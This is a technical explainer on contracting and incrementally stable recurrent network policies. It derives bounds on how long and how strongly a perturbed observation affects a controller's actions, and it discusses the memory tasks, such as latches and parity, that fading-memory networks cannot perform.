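# Contracting and incrementally stable recurrent networks: policies that provably forget perturbed observations

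## Contraction and incremental stability in a recurrent policy

A recurrent policy is a rule for choosing actions that keeps an internal memory and updates it with every new observation. Engineers use such policies where a single observation leaves out something the controller needs. A camera frame gives a drone its position but not its speed, for instance, and the policy can work out the speed only by combining several frames. The memory is usually the hidden state of a recurrent neural network, a vector of numbers that the network carries from one time step to the next. With h(t) for the hidden state, o(t) for the observation and a(t) for the action, the policy is a pair of functions:

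h(t+1) = f(h(t), o(t)),  a(t) = g(h(t))

Here f updates the memory, and g, the readout, turns the memory into an action.

An observation perturbation is a difference, accidental or adversarial, between the observation a policy receives and the true one. A policy without memory takes a wrong action only while the perturbation lasts. In a recurrent policy, the error can persist because the perturbed observation changes the hidden state h, and every later h is computed from it.

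In the simplest case, the hidden state is a single number, with h(t+1) = c·h(t) + o(t), and the action equals h. If two copies of this policy start in the same state and one receives a single observation that is too high by 1, their hidden states differ by 1 on the next step. Both copies receive the same observations after that, so the observations cancel in the difference between the states, and each step multiplies that difference by c. With c = 0.9, the difference is about 0.35 after ten steps and below 0.01 after 44. With c = 1, the unit keeps a running sum, and the error stays forever. With c = 1.1, the error passes 100 within 49 steps. Contracting networks extend the c = 0.9 case to large nonlinear networks.

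### Contraction, its rate and its overshoot

Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, call a model contracting if any two hidden states that receive the same inputs satisfy

|h(t) − h′(t)| ≤ K · α^t · |h(0) − h′(0)|

for some K > 0 and some α of at least 0 and below 1. The number α is the contraction rate, and a smaller α means faster forgetting. K is the overshoot, the constant by which the distance may first grow before the exponential shrinking takes over. (At t = 0 the inequality already forces K to be at least 1.) To apply the definition to a perturbation, start the clock when the perturbation ends. At that moment the disturbed and undisturbed copies are two different hidden states about to receive the same observations, which is the situation the inequality covers.

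A small linear example, using a matrix from the tutorial *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (Manchester, Revay and Wang, 2021), shows where overshoot comes from. The matrix has rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0). If a network multiplies its hidden state by this matrix at each step, a difference of 1 in the second coordinate becomes a difference of 2 in the first, then 1, then 0.5. The rate is 0.5, but the overshoot factor K has to be about 4.1. If the second coordinate is multiplied by ten before distance is measured, the same matrix shrinks every difference to at most 0.54 of its size in one step. Differences can therefore shrink steadily in a weighted norm even when they double at first in the ordinary norm. Converting the weighted bound back to ordinary distance introduces a constant overshoot factor, here at most 10.

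Incremental stability, the convergence of any two solutions toward each other, was studied before it had that name. Tran, Rüffer and Kellett (2016), in *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems*, trace it to work on forced oscillators by the German mathematicians Trefftz and Reissig, and then to Yoshizawa, who studied it as "extreme stability". In Russian-language work, Demidovič developed a related notion in which every solution converges to one bounded reference solution.

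Modern contraction analysis dates from a 1998 paper by Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine, which introduced a local test for a global property. The test checks that the derivative of f with respect to h shrinks every infinitesimal displacement, if necessary after a change of coordinates, so there is no need to construct a distance between two far-apart trajectories. If each small piece of a curve joining two hidden states gets shorter at every step, the whole curve does too. Tran and colleagues point out that the change of coordinates must stay within fixed limits, because a scale that itself shrinks over time can make a growing difference look like a shrinking one. They also prove that, for differentiable systems in discrete time, contraction in this sense is equivalent to incremental stability with an exponential rate.

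Requiring an exponential rate is stronger than requiring only that hidden states converge. The unit h(t+1) = tanh(h(t) + o(t)) brings any two hidden states together under any shared inputs, but in the worst case the convergence keeps slowing. Two copies that start at 1 and −1 and receive zeros are still about 0.24 apart after 100 steps and 0.024 apart after 10,000. This decay is too slow to be bounded by a constant times α^t for any α below 1.

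### Different observations, and the resulting actions

Contraction describes how copies of a network converge when they receive the same observations, but during a perturbation the copies receive different ones. In the unit h(t+1) = 0.5·h(t) + o(t)², the distance between any two hidden states halves at each step under the same observations, so the contraction rate is 0.5 with no overshoot. But a reading of 101 instead of 100 moves the next hidden state by 201, and a reading of 1,001 instead of 1,000 moves it by 2,001. The unit forgets perturbations quickly, but even an error of 1 in a reading can move its hidden state arbitrarily far if the reading is large enough.

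Incremental input-to-state stability supplies the missing limit. David Angeli introduced it in 2002, fitting incremental stability into the existing control-theory framework of input-to-state stability, which bounds a system's state by the size of its inputs. Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, state it for recurrent networks: the distance between two hidden-state trajectories is at most a term that starts from their initial distance and fades to zero, plus a term that grows with the largest difference between their inputs. Singh and Raman (2025), in *Echo State Networks as State-Space Models*, give a more concrete version. Suppose that one step of the network satisfies

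|f(h, o) − f(h′, o′)| ≤ α·|h − h′| + L·|o − o′|

where L measures how strongly an observation can move the hidden state. Applying the inequality again and again gives

|h(t) − h′(t)| ≤ α^t · |h(0) − h′(0)| + L · Σ α^(t−1−k) · |o(k) − o′(k)|

with the sum running over k from 0 to t − 1. Every past discrepancy between the observations enters the sum, and its weight shrinks by the factor α with each step that has gone by since. This is more informative than the version with the largest input difference, whose second term does not fade after the perturbation stops. There one has to restart the clock and let the first term do the forgetting.

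Neither inequality mentions the action. A Lipschitz bound does. For sequences it takes the form of an incremental l2 gain: Revay and colleagues require that, from the same initial hidden state,

‖a − a′‖ ≤ γ · ‖o − o′‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares over all steps up to any chosen time. The single number γ covers the whole path from observation to action, readout included. A finite γ also implies that the effect of a brief perturbation on the actions dies out in the end, since the squared deviations have a finite sum. It gives no timetable, though. Take a network that stores each observation and outputs it unchanged 1,000 steps later. Its γ is 1, which looks excellent, and a corrupted observation comes back at full strength 1,000 steps after the fact.

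The same delay line is also contracting. Its memory holds no trace of an error after 1,000 steps, so it can be assigned any rate, but a rate of 0.99 requires an overshoot of about 23,000. A rate therefore means very little without its overshoot. Someone building a policy wants α and K for how long an error lasts, L for its size in the hidden state, and γ for its total effect on the actions. Bullo, Coogan and colleagues note in *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation* that contraction is itself a kind of Lipschitz property of the map from initial conditions to solutions.

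### Why bounded or locally stable states are not enough

A network can have a bounded hidden state and still suffer lasting errors. Many common networks keep their hidden state bounded automatically. Bonassi and colleagues prove that the hidden state of a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a widely used recurrent cell with learned gates that control how much of its old state it keeps, always enters the range from −1 to 1 in finite time and stays there. To prove incremental stability, they need a further condition on the weights. Manchester and colleagues observe that the hidden states of an ordinary sigmoid network can be chaotic, so that nearby trajectories rapidly separate even though they all stay bounded.

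A recurrent network can fail to forget a perturbed observation even if it isn't chaotic. Jaeger (2001), in *The "echo state" approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*, considers a single unit, h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + o(t)). When the observations are all zero, the unit has two stable states, at about 0.96 and −0.96. Having several stable hidden states under the same input is called multistability. If the unit is in the upper state and receives a single false reading of −3, its hidden state jumps to about −0.80 and then settles at −0.96, where it remains for as long as the true observations stay at zero.

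Jaeger's report comes from reservoir computing, a branch of machine learning in which the recurrent network's weights are fixed, usually at random values, and only the readout is trained. The field calls forgetting the echo state property, which means that the infinite past of the inputs uniquely determines the current hidden state, regardless of the network's initial state. It is the same idea as contraction, but doesn't require an exponential rate. Yildiz, Jaeger and Kiebel (2012), in *Re-Visiting the Echo State Property*, show that it is equivalent to a uniform version of incremental stability, in which a single sequence that tends to zero bounds the distance between any two hidden states driven by the same admissible inputs.

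Yildiz and colleagues mainly wanted to correct a widespread error. Many users of these networks scaled the weight matrix until its spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue, fell below 1, and assumed that this guaranteed the echo state property. It does for a linear network, because the difference between two solutions obeys the same equation as a single solution without input. But in a nonlinear network, the spectral radius at rest describes only the behaviour near the resting point. Yildiz and colleagues construct a network of two tanh units with a spectral radius of 0.977 and a stable resting point at zero. It has two other stable states, near (0.999, 0.438) and (−0.999, −0.438). We can calculate from their weights that a push of 0.05 on the second unit fades away, while a push of 0.1 moves the network permanently to one of these distant states. An engineer who tried only small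 pushes would measure steady forgetting at a rate of about 0.98 and wrongly conclude that the network forgets all perturbations.

### Contraction everywhere, or only where the policy usually goes

Whether a network contracts can also depend on what it observes. If the observations of Jaeger's unit always lie between 3 and 4, its two stable states disappear. The argument of the tanh is then at least 1, where the curve is flat enough that each step shrinks differences between states to at most 0.84 of their size. Manjunath and Jaeger (2013), in *Echo State Property Linked to an Input*, explain that tanh is steepest around zero and flattens for large arguments, so strong inputs tend to make a network forget, and a constant zero input carries the greatest risk that it won't. They therefore define the echo state property for one input sequence at a time. *Transitions in echo index and dependence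 on input repetitions* (2023) extends this with an echo index, the number of separate stable responses a network has to a given input sequence.

For a policy under perturbation, a guarantee restricted to hidden states near the usual trajectories is much weaker than one restricted to a range of observations. Jaeger's unit with observations between 3 and 4 contracts from every hidden state between −1 and 1. A single false reading of −5 moves its hidden state from nearly 1 to nearly −1, but once true readings of 3 return, the gap from the unperturbed state falls below 0.001 within two steps. The unit recovers even though the false reading was outside the permitted range, because recovery depends only on the observations that come afterwards. When the guarantee is restricted to nearby hidden states, a large enough perturbation can push the network out of the region where the guarantee holds,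 as in the two-unit network.

Manjunath and Jaeger prove that if the inputs come from an ergodic source, roughly one whose long-run averages are the same in every run, the network has the echo state property with probability either one or zero. Good behaviour on typical data from such a source is therefore decent evidence of good behaviour on further data from it. This evidence does not cover inputs from an attacker, who is a different source, and it may not cover inputs from the environment after the policy has taken a few wrong actions.

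Contraction for all inputs and all hidden states avoids these worries, and it is the natural aim when an adversary may be choosing the perturbations. But it also constrains the weights to handle inputs that may never occur. Manjunath and Jaeger regard the usual conditions as unnecessarily strict for this reason, and Yildiz and colleagues report that a spectral radius well above 1 works best in many applications. A local guarantee would constrain the weights less, but using one requires knowing exactly where it holds, and Bullo and colleagues still list mapping such regions among the field's research priorities.

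Whether to build a contracting policy thus depends partly on how many steps a perturbation will keep altering the actions, given the contraction rate, the overshoot and the readout. It also depends on what the policy can no longer compute, since it cannot hold one of two stable states indefinitely as Jaeger's unit does at zero input, and on how much the constraint reduces performance on the task.

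## Calculating how long a perturbed observation affects the actions

Two copies of the same policy start an episode in the same hidden state. One receives the true observations o(t), and the other receives o′(t), which differs from o(t) at some steps. The distance between their hidden states is d(t) = |h(t) − h′(t)|, and the size of the perturbation is ε(t) = |o(t) − o′(t)|. The calculation keeps the true observations fixed, although in a real environment a wrong action also changes what the policy observes next.

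### From one step to many

The distance after one more step is |f(h, o) − f(h′, o′)|, where both the hidden state and the observation differ. Adding and subtracting f(h′, o) separates the two causes:

d(t+1) ≤ |f(h, o) − f(h′, o)| + |f(h′, o) − f(h′, o′)|

The first term compares two hidden states that receive the same observation, so contraction limits it to α·d(t). The second compares two observations that arrive in the same hidden state, so it is at most L·ε(t). Together they give Singh and Raman's one-step inequality in terms of d and ε:

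d(t+1) ≤ α·d(t) + L·ε(t)

Only the true observation o appears in the first term, so the network needs to contract only under true observations, but L has to hold for every false reading that might occur. Kozachkov, Wensing and Slotine (2022) use the same step in *Generalization in Supervised Learning Through Riemannian Contraction* to compare two runs of a training algorithm whose data sets differ in one example. In their case, a perturbation occurs whenever the algorithm draws the replaced example.

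For a plain recurrent network, h(t+1) = tanh(W·h(t) + U·o(t)), both constants can be computed from the weights. Miller and Hardt (2019) show in *Stable Recurrent Models* that α can be the norm of W, the largest factor by which W stretches any vector, if that norm is below 1. L can be the norm of U. *A Learning Stability Profile for Finite-Dimensional Learning Dynamics* (2025) extends this to weight matrices that change from step to step, as long as their norms stay within the same limits.

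Now suppose that a single observation is wrong, by ε. The next hidden state is off by at most L·ε. All later observations are true, so each further step multiplies the bound by α, and after k of them

d ≤ L·ε·α^k

If every observation is wrong by up to ε, each step adds another L·ε while the earlier contributions shrink. The total is at most L·ε·(1 + α + α² + …), which never exceeds

L·ε / (1 − α)

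This is the upper bound for a perturbation at every step. In *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning*, Davydov and Bullo (2024) give the corresponding bound for continuous time, which is L·ε/c if differences shrink like e^(−ct).

Neither bound can be improved without knowing more about the network. The linear unit h(t+1) = α·h(t) + L·o(t) matches the single-perturbation bound exactly, and it approaches the other bound if every reading is too high by ε. An attacker or a miscalibrated sensor can cause this constant error.

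### A worked example

If the readout g has Lipschitz constant G, an error in the hidden state causes an action error at most G times as large. This follows from the general rule that Lipschitz constants multiply when functions are chained, which Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. A single perturbation therefore changes the action by at most G·L·ε·α^k.

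Recovery time is the number of steps after a perturbation ends until the output stays within a chosen tolerance τ of the unperturbed output. The bound guarantees recovery by the first whole number k with

k ≥ ln(G·L·ε / τ) / ln(1/α)

Let L·ε = 0.1, G = 2 and τ = 0.01. The output error starts at no more than 0.2, so it has to shrink by at most a factor of 20 to reach τ.

| Contraction rate α | Recovery after one wrong observation | Ceiling on output error, every observation wrong | Recovery after a long run of wrong observations |
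|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29 steps | 2 | 51 steps |
| 0.99 | 299 steps | 20 | 757 steps |
| 0.999 | 2,995 steps | 200 | 9,899 steps |

For a controller that acts 50 times a second, the recovery times in the first column are about 0.6 seconds, 6 seconds and one minute. Raising the rate α from 0.99 to 0.999 makes both the recovery time and the ceiling ten times as large. Both are roughly inversely proportional to 1 − α, since ln(1/α) is close to 1 − α when α is near 1.

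The last column counts steps from when the output error is already at its upper bound. Miller and Hardt derive the same expression to find how many recent inputs a contracting network needs to reproduce its own output if it ignores all older ones. The number is ln(G·L·B / ((1 − α)·τ)) / ln(1/α), where B bounds the size of the inputs. Except for the size of the inputs, this is the same requirement as forgetting a long corrupted past. Setting L·B = 0.1 gives 51, 757 and 9,899 inputs.

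Ordinary sensor noise usually causes output errors far below the ceiling. If each reading in the linear unit is wrong by ε in a random direction, the errors partly cancel, and the output error has a standard deviation of G·L·ε/√(1 − α²). That is about 0.46, 1.4 and 4.5 for the three rates, against ceilings of 2, 20 and 200. An engineer who only needs to handle independent noise can use these figures for a linear network, but they do not bound the error from an adversary who always pushes the readings the same way.

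### What a weighted norm adds

If a network shrinks differences only in a weighted norm, both bounds include an overshoot factor K. Suppose the weighted length of any vector lies between m and M times its ordinary length. A perturbation then starts with weighted length at most M·L·ε, which is multiplied by at most α at each step. After k steps its ordinary length is at most (M/m)·L·ε·α^k, so K = M/m. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) places its limits on the squared weighted length instead, so there K is the square root of the upper limit divided by the lower.

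In Kozachkov and colleagues' discrete-time formula, the factor K multiplies both the ceiling and the fading term. With K = 10, the ceilings in the example rise tenfold, to 20, 200 and 2,000, but the guaranteed recovery times rise only from 29, 299 and 2,995 steps to 51, 528 and 5,296, because they grow with the logarithm of K.

The bound can often be tightened by measuring L from the observation to the weighted hidden state, and G from the weighted hidden state to the action, instead of converting to ordinary distance and back. For example, the earlier matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0) contracts at a rate of 0.54 when the second coordinate counts ten times as much. If observations enter only through the first coordinate and the readout uses only that coordinate, the weighting changes neither L nor G, and the overshoot of 10 disappears from the action bound.

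Certificates also differ in which quantity their rate describes. In the proof by Revay and colleagues, the squared weighted distance shrinks by a factor of α per step, so the distance itself shrinks by a factor of √α. Their condition for a prescribed rate has the same form, so entering 0.9 guarantees a distance rate of about 0.95, and the 29 steps in the example become 57.

### From output bounds to actions

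For continuous actions, such as a steering angle or a motor torque, the bound on the output also bounds the change in the action. In the example with a rate of 0.9, one wrong observation changes the command by at most 0.2 at first and by at most 0.01 from step 29 onward. Limiting the command to the motor's range cannot increase the difference.

A policy with discrete actions usually computes a score for each action and takes the highest. A small change in the scores either leaves the chosen action the same or switches it to a different one. If no score changes by more than η, the action stays the same whenever the margin, the gap between the highest and second-highest scores, exceeds 2η, because the highest score can fall by at most η and any other can rise by at most η. If η instead limits the Euclidean length of the change in the whole score vector, a margin above √2·η is enough, as *Lipschitz-Margin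 Training* (2018) shows for image classifiers, because two scores cannot both change by the full η.

In the example, where the readout produces action scores, a single wrong observation changes the score vector by at most 0.2·α^k after k steps. If the margin between the top two scores is always above 0.283, the wrong observation never changes the chosen action. With a margin of 0.1, the choice is guaranteed to be unaffected after 10 steps for α = 0.9, 104 for α = 0.99 and 1,040 for α = 0.999. If every observation is wrong, the margins needed to guarantee the same choice are about 2.8, 28 and 283, respectively.

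The rule holds whether the margin is computed from the perturbed or the unperturbed scores. A deployed policy has only one set of scores, which may be perturbed. If their margin exceeds the limit, the unperturbed policy would have chosen the same action, so the controller can check the guarantee at every step without the true observation.

Nie, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, base a memoryless policy on the margin rule. No score in their network can change by more than the largest change in any single entry of the observation, so a margin of at least 2ε protects the choice against every perturbation of up to ε per entry. They train the network to copy a conventional policy, with a penalty that widens the margin wherever the network copies the decision correctly but the scores are too close. A recurrent policy could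 use the same training, but its η would have to include the remaining effect of earlier perturbations.

Making the scores less sensitive doesn't by itself make the choice of action more robust. Multiplying all the scores by 0.1 reduces the Lipschitz constant and the margin by the same factor, so the choice is just as fragile. *CROP* (2021) averages a policy's action values over random noise in the observation, which involves a related trade-off. More noise makes the averaged values smoother but also brings the top two closer together, which can shrink the certified range of perturbations.

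Some policies draw their action at random, with probabilities given by the softmax of the scores. Luo and colleagues show that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, correcting the value of 1 found in earlier work. A score change of 0.2 therefore changes the vector of probabilities by at most 0.1. For a policy with four actions, this means that the probability of any action or group of actions changes by at most 0.1, with no margin required.

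### Total error and the time at which it ends

In control engineering, a signal's energy is the sum of its squares over all steps. The incremental l2 gain γ limits the total energy of the action error but not when the error occurs, as in the 1,000-step delay line.

A gain of γ limits how many steps can have a large error. After a single perturbation of size ε, the squared errors add up to at most γ²ε², so fewer than γ²ε²/τ² steps can have an error above τ. In the example, suppose ε = 1 and L = 0.1. With a rate of α = 0.9, the network has a gain of at most G·L/(1 − α) = 2. This gain alone would allow the error to exceed 0.01 at nearly 40,000 steps, which could occur at any time in the future. The rate guarantees that the error stays at or below 0.01 from step 29.

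The gain has the same weakness under a lasting perturbation. If every observation is wrong by up to ε for N steps, the gain limits the root-mean-square action error to γ·ε, which is 2 in the example. But it still allows all of the error's energy to fall in one step, where the error would be γ·ε·√N. For N = 10,000 that is 200, while the rate limits the error to 2 at every step.

A decay rate can be calculated from a gain, but it is usually a poor estimate. Boczar, Lessard and colleagues (2017), in *Exponential Stability Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, study linear systems in feedback with a nonlinear component, a structure that includes Revay and colleagues' networks. They note that a finite gain often implies exponential stability, but show in examples that the decay rates calculated from it can be very conservative. They instead test a chosen rate ρ directly. They multiply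 each signal at step k by ρ^(−k) before measuring its energy, so late errors count for much more than early ones. If the gain stays finite under this weighting, errors must decay at least as fast as ρ^k. They then search over ρ for the fastest rate that the test can confirm.

Suppose two copies of a policy receive observations that differ by ε at a single step. If the weighted gain from the difference in observations to the difference in actions is Γ, their actions k steps later differ by at most Γ·ε·ρ^k. The delay line also has a finite weighted gain, but it is no longer small. At ρ = 0.99 it is about 23,000, the same as the delay line's overshoot at that rate.

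Bounds calculated from rates, by contrast, can greatly exaggerate the error. Under a lasting perturbation of size ε, the delay line's output is never wrong by more than ε, and its ordinary gain of 1 correctly limits the root-mean-square error to ε. But the bound calculated from the rate of 0.99 and the overshoot of 23,000 is 2.3 million times ε. That calculation multiplies the worst case of each part, whereas a gain certificate covers the whole path from observation to action at once.

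It makes sense to certify both contraction and the gain. Revay and colleagues prove that every network satisfying their contraction condition has some finite gain, but this gain may be enormous unless the designer prescribes it. *BoBDeLaN* (2026), a method for robot control, uses such networks to summarise recent measurements and fixes the gain in advance. Without contraction, a gain calculated over a finite horizon may be of little use beyond it, because the Lipschitz constant of an unstable network can grow without limit as the horizon gets longer (*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, 2025).

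### When the bound stops being useful

A valid bound can be too weak to support any decision, most often because the rate is close to 1. At α = 0.9999, the example needs 29,956 steps to recover. In an episode of 1,000 steps with every observation wrong, the bound on the output error reaches 190, compared with 200 for a network that forgets nothing. The network is contracting, but the episode is too short for contraction to lower the bound much.

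A large L affects the size of the error more than the recovery time. Multiplying L by ten multiplies the initial error and the ceiling by ten at every rate, while it adds about 22 steps to the recovery time at a rate of 0.9 and about 2,300 at 0.999. Camera images make the error worse because small changes to many pixels add up. If each pixel of an 84-by-84 image is wrong by one brightness level out of 255, the perturbation has a Euclidean size of 0.33. Any image-processing layers in front of the recurrent network also multiply L by their Lipschitz constants, so three layers with a constant of 10 each contribute a factor of 1,000. Clipping the observations to their physical range helps, because it limits ε and can give a finite L to a network that otherwise has none. For example, the unit that adds the square of its observation has L = 20 if its observations are clipped to between −10 and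 10.

With discrete actions, the guarantee also fails when the top two actions are nearly tied. In the example, with a margin of 0.001, it takes 54 steps at a rate of 0.9, and 5,643 at 0.999, before the perturbation can no longer change the chosen action. A policy with frequent near-ties may therefore have a good rate and still offer almost no guarantee about its actions.

Sometimes the network's limited range gives a better bound than the contraction calculation. The entries of a tanh network's hidden state lie between −1 and 1, so two states with 64 entries are at most 16 apart, and with a readout constant of 2 their outputs differ by at most 32. This bound is tighter than the ceiling of 200 at a rate of 0.999. If the action is a motor command between −1 and 1, no error can exceed 2, so even the ceiling of 2 at a rate of 0.9 is uninformative.

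The rate is still useful in such cases because it limits how long recovery takes once the observations are true again. The calculation then starts from the largest possible distance instead of the ceiling. With 64 entries and a rate of 0.999, this gives 8,067 steps instead of 9,899. *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2025) bounds the recovery time of LSTM networks starting from the range of the hidden state, so its bound needs no data about the perturbation.

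Actual recovery is often much faster than these bounds, since α describes the worst combination of hidden state and observation. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026), random disturbances to the hidden states of trained policies mostly died away, both in mazes and in the Procgen suite of video games. But in two of the games, Bossfight and Bigfish, they could cause long excursions before the hidden state settled. Typical recovery times are therefore a poor substitute for even a loose bound.

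A smaller α strengthens the bound, but it also limits how long true observations can affect the output, because the calculation applies to any difference between two observations. At a rate of 0.9, a true observation that differs from another by ε changes the output by less than 0.01 after 29 steps. If the right action depends on something the policy saw 200 steps ago, a network that forgets this quickly may have forgotten it.

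## Deciding whether the task can be done with fading memory

A policy has fading memory if its dependence on a past observation shrinks toward zero as the observation gets older. Every contracting policy with a continuous readout and bounded observations has fading memory. Not every task can be done with fading memory, and checking this before choosing an architecture takes less effort than finding out after training one.

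### How much of the past a contracting network uses

Miller and Hardt compare a contracting network with a truncated copy of itself. At every step, the truncated copy starts again from a hidden state of zero and processes only the last k observations. By the same sum that bounds a lasting perturbation, the hidden state of the full network never gets further from zero than L·B/(1−α), where B bounds the size of the observations. (This assumes coordinates in which a zero state with zero input stays at zero.) The two copies were therefore at most that far apart k steps ago. They have received the same observations since then, so their hidden states now differ by at most

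α^k · L·B / (1 − α)

Multiplying by G and solving for k gives the window lengths calculated earlier, such as 757 observations at a rate of 0.99. The required k grows only logarithmically as the tolerance τ shrinks, like log(1/τ)/log(1/α). Halving the tolerance adds about 7 observations at a rate of 0.9 and about 690 at 0.999.

A policy with a long enough sliding window can therefore do anything a contracting network can, up to a small error. Miller and Hardt extend this to training by proving that gradient descent with shrinking step sizes leads the full and truncated networks to nearly the same weights, if the window length k grows with the logarithm of the number of training steps.

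This means the builder could instead feed the last k observations to a network without recurrence. Such a policy forgets a false reading completely after k steps and needs no certificate to prove it. But it has to store and process the whole window, and Miller and Hardt note that a feed-forward version with separate weights for each step has k times as many weights. The trade may be worthwhile for a window of 10 observations but probably not for one of 757.

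If the hidden state stays in a bounded region, the argument holds even when the observations are unbounded. Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén show in *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections* that any two histories ending in the same n observations lead to hidden states at most α^n times the region's diameter apart. One of their networks averages its old state with the new observation. If both have equal weight and the observations are 0 or 1, the hidden state's binary digits after the point are the past observations, newest first. Two histories that share their last ten observations therefore agree in the first ten digits, so their states are less than 0.001 apart.

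A definite memory machine is a device whose output depends only on its last k inputs, for some fixed k. Hammer and Tiño (2003), in *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines*, prove that these machines can approximate any contracting recurrent network as closely as desired, on sequences of any length. Conversely, any definite memory machine can be simulated by a contracting network. They also show that contracting networks with a fixed contraction rate can learn reliably from a finite number of examples, whatever distribution the examples come from, which recurrent networks in general cannot do.

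Training usually begins with the "small weights" of their title, so many recurrent networks start out contracting. Tiňo and colleagues find that even untrained networks group histories by their recent observations well enough to yield useful predictive models. They recommend such models as baselines, because a trained network that does no better may not be using a longer memory.

### Holding a bit and computing parity

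A finite-state machine, which moves among a fixed number of states according to its inputs, can perform some tasks that a definite memory machine cannot. Paaßen, Schulz and colleagues (2020), in *Reservoir Memory Machines as Neural Computers*, give an example with two input symbols, a and b. The machine must output 1 if the sequence is a single a followed only by b's, and 0 otherwise, so it must remember the first symbol for as long as the b's continue.

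No contracting network with a continuous readout can remember the first symbol through an arbitrarily long run of b's. While the b's arrive, the network applies the same contracting map at every step, so its hidden state approaches the same fixed point whatever the first symbol was. Because the readout is continuous, the outputs for the two possible first symbols also approach each other, and after enough b's they cannot be 1 in one case and 0 in the other.

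The same proof shows that a contracting policy cannot hold any bit forever. Suppose that a sign at the entrance to a corridor shows a robot whether to turn left or right at the far end, and that every observation in between looks the same. If the corridor is long enough, a contracting policy with continuous actions will take almost the same action at the end whichever way the sign pointed.

A policy that takes the highest-scoring action has a discontinuous readout, so the proof doesn't cover it. Such a policy can still succeed in exact arithmetic. Let h(t+1) = 0.5·h(t) + o(t) start at zero, with o = 1 for a "left" sign and 0 for everything else, and let the policy turn left whenever h is above zero. After a left sign, h halves at every step but never reaches zero, so the policy turns correctly at any distance. But within 30 steps h is about one billionth, so tiny noise in the observations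 can push it below zero, and double-precision arithmetic rounds it to zero after 1,075 halvings.

Contracting networks fail at parity, the task of reporting whether the number of 1s so far is even. If every observation is 1, the hidden state settles at a fixed point, but the correct answer changes at every step.

Some networks that can hold a bit forever also fail at parity. Knorozova and Ronca (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades*, study networks in which each recurrent unit reads the earlier units but not the later ones. If the units use tanh and have positive recurrent weights, the regular languages these networks can recognise are exactly the star-free ones. These are roughly the patterns a finite-state machine can recognise without counting in cycles, and they exclude parity. A tanh unit that multiplies its state by its input instead of adding the two can compute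 parity, because one input value can flip the sign of the state while the other preserves it.

A state space model is a sequence model whose hidden state follows a linear recurrence. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) proves that such a model with nonnegative gates cannot recognise parity at every length in finite precision. During a long run of 1s, each entry of its hidden state either converges or diverges, so the output eventually stops changing. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (2026) shows that the theorem holds for floating-point numbers but fails for unsigned integers, which wrap around. A 4-bit counter goes from 15 back to 0, and because 16 is even, its count always has the right parity.

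All these impossibility results require sequences of unlimited length. Paaßen and colleagues point out that a contracting network can, in principle, recognise any finite set of sequences. If no episode exceeds 1,000 steps, a 1,000-step delay line is contracting and stores the entire history, so a readout can find the sign at the entrance or compute parity. However, the hidden state then needs 1,000 entries per observed number, and the readout must stay sensitive to the oldest of them.

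Another option is to add a separate memory. In Paaßen and colleagues' reservoir memory machine, a trained classifier controls when a contracting network stores its hidden state and when it returns to a stored one. With this addition, the network can recognise every regular language, and it loses the echo state property only when the classifier triggers a recall. However, the design never erases a stored entry, so if a policy uses it, a false reading that triggers a write can affect the policy's actions for the rest of the episode.

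### What it takes to flip a latch

Jaeger's unit, h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + o(t)), can store one bit. Knorozova and Ronca show that tanh units with positive recurrent weights can work as flip-flops, digital circuits that store one bit and respond to the commands set, reset and read. In Jaeger's unit, a large positive observation sets the bit, a large negative one resets it, and one near zero leaves it unchanged.

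When the observations are zero, the unit has a third resting point at 0, between its stable states at about ±0.957. The curve has a slope of 2 near 0, so small deviations double at each step and the unit moves away. Near ±0.957 the slope is only about 0.17, so each step removes about five-sixths of a small deviation.

Suppose the unit is at the upper resting point and receives a single reading o, followed by zeros. Its next state is tanh(1.915 + o), which is negative only if o is below −1.915. The unit then settles at the resting point with the same sign as that state. A reading of −1.90 leaves the state at 0.015, and it climbs back to within 0.01 of the upper resting point in nine steps. A reading of −1.93 leaves the state at −0.015, and it falls to −0.957 and stays there.

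A much smaller reading can flip the unit if it persists. As a constant observation o becomes more negative, the upper resting point moves down, and it disappears when the curve tanh(2h + o) is tangent to the line where the next state equals the current one. The curve's slope there is 1, so 2(1 − h²) = 1 and h = 0.707. Solving 0.707 = tanh(1.414 + o) gives o = −0.533. If o stays below this value long enough, the state falls to the lower resting point and remains near it when the observations return to zero. With readings of −0.6, the unit can still recover after eleven in a row, but the twelfth flips it.

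If every reading stays above −0.533, the unit never flips from its upper resting point, however long the sequence. A higher observation always gives a higher next state, so the state never falls below 0.707. The latch can therefore hold a bit indefinitely despite small perturbations, even adversarial ones, which no contracting network can do. But a perturbation beyond the threshold changes the bit permanently, whereas a contracting network recovers from perturbations of any size.

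Unbounded noise eventually erases the latch's stored bit too. *Do RNN and LSTM have Long Memory?* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) considers recurrent networks that receive their own noisy outputs as inputs, with noise that can take any value. It proves that if the activation and output functions are continuous and bounded, the influence of the current state on the probabilities of later states fades exponentially, even when the network isn't contracting. A latch that receives nothing but noise is a special case. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, nearly 3% of readings are low enough that a single one flips the latch from its upper resting point. With much weaker noise, the bit can outlast any realistic episode, so the theorem is not always a practical limit.

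### Cues and corruptions fade at the same rate

Let a cue be a true observation that differs by ε from what the policy would otherwise have seen, and a corruption be a false reading that differs by the same amount. The earlier bound, G·L·ε·α^k, limits how much either one can change the output after k steps. If the corruption is identical to the cue, it produces the same hidden state, and no network, contracting or not, can tell the two apart from that reading alone.

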